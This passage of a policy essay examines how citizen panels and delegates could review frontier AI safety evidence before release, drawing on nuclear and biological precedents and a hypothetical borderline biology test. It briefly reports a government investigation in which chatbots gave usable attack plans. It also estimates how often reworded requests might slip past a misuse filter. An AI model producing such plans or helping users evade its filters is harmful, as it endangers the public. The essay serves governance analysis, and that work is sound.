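Members of the UK Parliament, most of whom are not AI specialists, have tried to see some of that evidence. On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment. White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, writing that the omitted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers (White, 2026). She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

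Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a good reason not to publish the material did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in private. White's letter had not explained why confidential access would be unsafe, though every additional reader adds some risk of a leak. Byrne based his request on his committee's responsibility to scrutinize AI, whereas the American radiation board could have cited a statute that entitles it to any information it considers relevant.

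## How lay members could take part in frontier AI risk review

AI companies have asked members of the public how their models should behave. Asking the public whether a particular model is safe enough to release would be a much larger step. In most published proposals, ordinary people would only set values or rules, while experts would read the safety evidence. The proposals include little detail on what a lay member would see, sign or publish, so much of it has to come from the nuclear and biological cases.

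### Proposals for a public role

Many of the proposals rely on sortition, which means choosing people by lottery so that a group resembles the population. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for using it to govern AI.

In September 2026 two of them, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, proposed a more specific use for the idea. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares the AI race to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. The hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Each would rather share the stag, but will leave to catch a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. Similarly, companies and countries might all prefer a slower pace but fear that a rival won't keep to it.

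Landemore and Tang conclude that those racing to build frontier AI need assurance more than coercion. Evaluators can check whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, but a rival has little reason to trust evaluators whom the company invited and who apply the company's own risk thresholds. Landemore and Tang therefore want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and governments. Their point about thresholds is good, but the assembly would still need someone to tell it what was happening inside the companies. If the same evaluators did that, the assembly would not learn about anything they had missed.

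Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI law at the University of Texas, has published a more detailed plan. In Frazier (2026), *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, a lottery picks 100 Americans for two-year terms on a "People's AI Constitution Council". After a three-month briefing, they choose three constitutions, the documents that set out how a model should behave. Companies, research groups and anyone who gathers 100,000 signatures can submit drafts. The federal AI testing center, CAISI, analyzes the drafts and evaluates how models trained on them perform. A company that wants federal contracts has to train its models on one of the three. (The center now has a different name but remains in the Commerce Department, according to Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*.)

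Two features of Frazier's Council would suit a body that reviews test results, although the Council itself would not review them. First, members choose among finished options while a technical office explains the consequences, much as the Fernald task force did with land use. Second, a company that ignores their choice loses government business. The briefing is a weak spot because experts from government and industry would compile it.

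In *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, Antoine Vergne proposes several citizen juries working in parallel, one of which would review safety.

The clearest account of what such groups should leave alone is a blog post from August 2026, *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, by Xiyue. It separates four tasks:

- **Stating values**, including how much risk a society will accept. Assemblies do this well.
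- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Assemblies do this badly, because they meet slowly, lack specialized knowledge and might spread dangerous information.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials have to act quickly, but an assembly can set limits on their powers in advance.
- **Judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.** This again suits an assembly.

Xiyue's main evidence is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a national emissions target into policy proposals. The convention was a long public debate that did not center on secret information.

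Proposals from safety specialists focus on expert reviewers. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), the ideal reviewers of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) have technical expertise, access to the model and powers to gather information. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggests recruiting people with experience in safety engineering, risk modeling or AI evaluation. Neither passage includes members of the public among the reviewers. But the 2024 paper also recommends starting with provisional bodies that only advise and giving them power to decide later. This would be a sensible way to try out lay members too.

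Experts appear to favor some public role, though not a leading one. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts who should set the thresholds beyond which an AI system needs extra precautions. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), leaving this to AI companies alone averaged −1.43, while panels that include affected people along with companies, governments and academics averaged 1.08. Input from the people most affected by the risks averaged 1.04, but input from the general public averaged only 0.66. The survey measured expert opinion in autumn 2024 and did not test whether such a panel would set good thresholds.

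### What the trials have tested

The nearest thing to a trial was a public ranking of AI risks that the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) worked on with OpenAI in 2023. CIP (2023) reported that participants wanted regulation, cared more about good governance than about any specific risk, and worried about relying too heavily on technology that people do not understand. CIP's recommendations included tests for overreliance and close monitoring of models after release.

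Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI, according to Citizens Foundation (2023). OpenAI wrote that it had sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, had attended the discussion and was considering the findings in its wider work on public input. Under the Department of Energy's (DOE) rules for the cleanup boards, an agency should accept or reject each recommendation and give reasons, but OpenAI had not promised to do this.

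Other trials have been larger. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, describes several of them:

- In 2022 Meta had nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality.
- In 2023 Anthropic and CIP collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas it gave less biased answers than the standard model.
- In the same year OpenAI paid ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input.

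Landemore, who advised the OpenAI program, thinks it fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported. She also points out that a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026.

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab has used a stronger method, comparing participants with control groups to help separate the effect of discussion from a general shift in opinion. For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado debated proposals from Colorado's consumer AI law in October 2025. Several AI companies have also jointly backed a Stanford forum on AI agents, and Stanford FSI announced a second round for 2026 with more companies.

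These trials suggest that ordinary people can discuss AI policy productively and that a company can use what they say. The trials don't show how people would handle a confidential test report a few weeks before a launch, because the participants debated questions that could be discussed in public.

Companies also set their risk limits with little public input. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework a score of 10 percent for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators on how much risk to tolerate. The reviewers found no evidence that the company had asked the public about this.

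### Which questions need restricted details

Only some kinds of question in a release review require restricted information. The division of questions below is inferred from the historical cases, though it resembles Xiyue's.

| Question | What is needed to answer it | Who is best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help with a dangerous task? | The test questions, the model's answers and the scoring | Experts with full access |
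| How large is the remaining risk, and how sure are the testers? | Results, margins of error, disagreements and a list of what is missing | Experts write the summary, and lay members question it |
| Is that risk acceptable, and who should bear it? | The summary, the expected benefits and the alternatives | Lay members and elected officials, with expert advice |

Experts have to answer the first question, for the same reason that virologists had to read Fouchier's bird flu manuscript. They can often state their answer easily without revealing the dangerous details. For example, Kornbluh describes an investigation in which Government Accountability Office staff posed as would-be attackers. Four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the electricity grid, each in under 12 hours. Someone with expertise had to judge that the plans would work, but anyone can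 understand the finding without reading them.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of limit. A capability threshold describes something a model must not be able to do. A risk threshold states how much risk is too much. For example, a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Laypeople can debate risk thresholds more easily because they concern harm to people. But the experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed agreed that there are no reliable methods for estimating such risks. A single figure in a summary could therefore give lay members false confidence. They need the range of estimates and the reasons experts disagree.

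Even a perfect estimate would not answer the third question. According to the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants at a 2025 meeting on AI thresholds acknowledged that "how safe is safe enough?" involves value judgments, and that putting a number on a risk can hide those judgments. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats how to tie acceptable risk to actual harms as an unsolved problem, and lists affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

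Residents of Brussels have considered a similar question on a smaller scale. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, by Pop Stefanija and Heyman, describes a citizen jury on an imaginary AI system that would ration electricity during a shortage. Jurors had to weigh competing values but didn't need to know how to program the system.

The three questions affect one another. If a panel will accept almost no risk of a pandemic, the testers need a much larger study than they would for a risk of minor fraud. Lay members should therefore give their views before the tests as well as after them.

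### A borderline biology result

Suppose a company plans to release a model in six weeks, and its biological misuse tests have just given a borderline result. The company, the numbers and the panel in this example are hypothetical.

The testers recruited 200 people with no laboratory training and asked them to plan a harmless procedure that resembles a dangerous one. Half could use only the internet, and 20 of those 100 succeeded. The other half could also use the model, and 28 succeeded. The company had promised not to release a model that raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. The measured rise was eight points, so the model passed. But with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about 20.

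If the success rates stayed the same, a larger test would need about 3,500 people in each group before the margin of error excluded a rise of more than ten points. The company is unlikely to complete that test in six weeks, so somebody has to decide what to do while the answer is uncertain.

The company also has a filter that stopped 95 percent of dangerous requests in testing. A lay member who knows no biology could ask whether a user can reword a blocked request and try again. If each reworded request had an independent 5 percent chance of getting through, a user who made 20 attempts would have a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure could be much lower, because the company might ban the user after the third attempt or the filter might catch every version of the same request.

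The table sets out three ways to involve lay members. The times for people already in place are rough estimates.

| | Public panel | Delegate under a nondisclosure agreement | Cleared member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives | A public summary by the outside evaluators | The full test report and scoring records, without the most dangerous details | Classified government tests or intelligence |
| Asks | Is this much uncertainty acceptable? | Did the company follow its own rules, and is the summary fair? | Does the secret evidence change the answer? |
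| Can publish | Everything, including dissent | Whatever the agreement allows | A statement that has passed classification review |
| Time from scratch | Three months or more | About a month | Up to a year |
| Time if already in place | Two to three weeks | One to two weeks | One to two weeks, plus the review |

The public panel would have perhaps 25 members chosen by lottery. They would receive a summary containing the figures above, any disagreements among the evaluators, and a list of the subjects left out. It would also set out the choices: release the model as planned, offer it only to vetted users, wait for a better filter, or withhold it. Members might ask why the limit was ten points, and what the public would lose if the company waited three months.

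The company would need a standing panel that had already learned the basics when the result came in, because a panel recruited afterward could not report before the release date. The Cambridge board took four months on recombinant DNA, and Frazier's Council would spend three months on its briefing alone. A European Union panel of about 150 citizens on democratic resilience also took three months, according to AiSeek's *Citizens’ panel delivers 23 recommendations on democratic resilience* (2026).

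The panel would choose **the delegate** from among its members. She would check whether the company set its ten-point limit before it saw the result, whether it dropped any participants from the analysis, and whether it ran the test more than once and reported the best attempt. She wouldn't need the test questions for these checks.

The delegate's agreement should list in advance what she may say. The citizens who watched the chemical weapons evaluation could share only impressions. A better list would let her say whether the company followed its written procedure, how many evaluators disagreed with the conclusion, and whether a redaction hid something that would change a reader's mind. METR already has the last of these rights at Anthropic. The month for appointing a new delegate covers choosing her, vetting her, and negotiating the contract, but a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could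 easily prolong the negotiation.

**The cleared member** is needed only if some of the evidence is classified. A government laboratory might have tested the model on material that the company's staff cannot see, or an intelligence agency might know of a group that has tried to obtain the pathogen. The member would read the evidence in a secure room and ask how old it was and whether the agencies agreed. In public, she might say only that the classified evidence had made her more cautious.

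The one-year figure in the table comes from DOE's warning about Q clearances. Intelligence on a biological threat would normally require a different clearance, which might come sooner, but six weeks would still be optimistic for a new applicant. Even if a member already had clearance, classification review might not finish before the launch. In the Iowa workers' case, a methods document was still under review when the radiation board met to discuss it.

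The three routes would work best together, with the panel doing most of its work before the test. Months earlier, it could have recommended a rule for borderline results, for example that a model fails if the margin of error extends more than five points past the limit. The model in this case would fail, so the company would delay its release or restrict access. The delegate would need only a few days to confirm the figures, and nobody would have to debate acceptable risk with a launch date approaching. This applies Xiyue's idea for emergencies to a release. However, a rule written in advance may fit an unexpected result badly, and the company would then need the panel in a hurry.

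### Objections to lay review

The panel in the example never receives a biological method, which would be especially serious if leaked, and the delegate can check the company's conduct without one. Every reader still adds some risk, and a delegate could accidentally reveal something while answering a reporter's question. To reduce that risk, the company could have her read the file on its premises and leave her notes there. Commercial secrets are harder to separate from the evidence, since a rival would want the test scores themselves. Anthropic has already refused to show a parliamentary committee evidence of that kind.

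Some experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues doubted that the public, including the people most affected, knew enough to contribute much. They are right about the technical question. On the other questions, who helps the members matters more than what they know at the start. The radiation board's worker members could challenge a dose estimate because the board had its own technical contractor. A panel taught only by the company would mostly learn the company's reasons for releasing the model. The panel should have money to hire its own adviser, and should hear from evaluators who disagree. *Safety cases for frontier AI* mentions a useful way to do this, a "risk case" in which a third party argues that the system is unsafe.

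Company-run panels can also lend legitimacy to decisions the company has already made. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* makes this complaint about OpenAI's request for public input. The results were binding only if OpenAI chose to make them so, and the suggested topics left out those central to its profits, such as who decides on releasing new versions. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which consultation becomes a token exercise.

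Experience with the cleanup boards suggests some protections, although no one has tried them on an AI release. The company could record its planned decision before the panel meets, so that outsiders could see whether the advice changed anything. It could promise to answer each recommendation in writing before the launch. Members could keep the right to resign and explain why. If a company refuses all of these protections, people invited to join would do better to decline and criticize the release from outside.

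Delaying a model that would help people keeps them from benefiting, and a panel that needs three months for every release would soon lose its sponsors. Landemore proposes consulting the public at several speeds. AI systems would interview huge numbers of people and draft shared principles within months, participants would then improve the draft in online discussions, and citizens' assemblies would revise it over several years. Even the first stage is too slow for a single release, but it could supply the rules that a standing panel applies. That stage would also run on the companies' own models, which she admits are not neutral.

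DemocracyNext's *AI governance* treats some delay as a benefit, since deliberation could slow decisions "just enough" to make them legitimate and safer. The public may agree. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 86 percent of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. But people who support standards may not support a lay panel, and respondents did not have to name a product they would wait for.

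Unlike Fernald, a model that anyone can use from anywhere has no obvious local community. A national lottery would partly solve this by treating the whole country as the community, but it could miss the people with most at stake. For a biological risk, these include nurses, ambulance crews and hospital cleaners, who would meet an outbreak first. A panel could reserve a few seats for them, much as the radiation board has members who did the dangerous work. A national lottery would still leave out everyone abroad. Landemore and Tang's global assembly would include them, but it would be much harder to organize, and no government would be obliged to listen to it.

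### Where the nuclear and biological cases do not carry over

A lay panel on AI would have to work with more disputed estimates than the Fernald task force did. Many of the nuclear bodies dealt with contamination that already existed. Engineers at Fernald could dig up soil and measure the uranium in it, and the Oak Ridge contractors could search old files, but nobody can measure misuse that has not happened. The OECD's account of the 2025 meeting makes a similar point about aviation, where American regulators accept a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. Frontier models are new, keep changing and have many uses, so there is little past experience from which to calculate such a figure. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss its thresholds. That is a reason to start the discussion early, but it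 doesn't supply the missing data.

Few of the bodies had a say before the hazardous activity began. DOE's plants had been running for decades when it asked their neighbors for advice. The exceptions are more useful guides to AI. Cambridge's residents set conditions during a moratorium on the research, biosafety committees review experiments in advance, and the chemical weapons Dialogue helped to choose a technology before the plants were built. Public authorities gave two of these groups time to work when the city council paused the experiments and Congress froze the money for the incinerators. An AI company's panel would have to work to a launch date that the company had set and could refuse to move.

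A release date may also be too late, because companies start using their models internally well before then. A panel would also need to hear when internal use begins, which the public might not otherwise know, although that point is harder to define than a release.

The largest difference is the sponsor. A government agency answers to a legislature and has to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A company's own panel falls outside that law, and the company could close it without giving a reason. DOE also had no competitor that could take over the Fernald cleanup while it consulted the neighbors. A company that waits for its panel may lose customers to one that has none, which is the central fear in Landemore and Tang's stag hunt.

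A panel shared by several companies would reduce that disadvantage. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Austin notes that they modeled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, which works only because a federal agency oversees it, and that no such agency oversees the new body. Lay members of the body could question several companies at once, but those companies would fund the meetings.

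Competition law could complicate a shared panel as well. According to Austin, the companies have called antitrust law the biggest obstacle to cooperating on safety. A White House agreement in September 2026 seemed to allow them to meet and set safety standards, but the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating several of the signatories. If a joint panel advised three competitors to hold back their models for the same month, the companies' lawyers would probably want a clearer promise of protection from antitrust action than the agreement offers.

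Companies can share evidence with a lay delegate more easily than the nuclear agencies could, because they control most of it themselves and can show it to the delegate as soon as the two sides agree on a contract.
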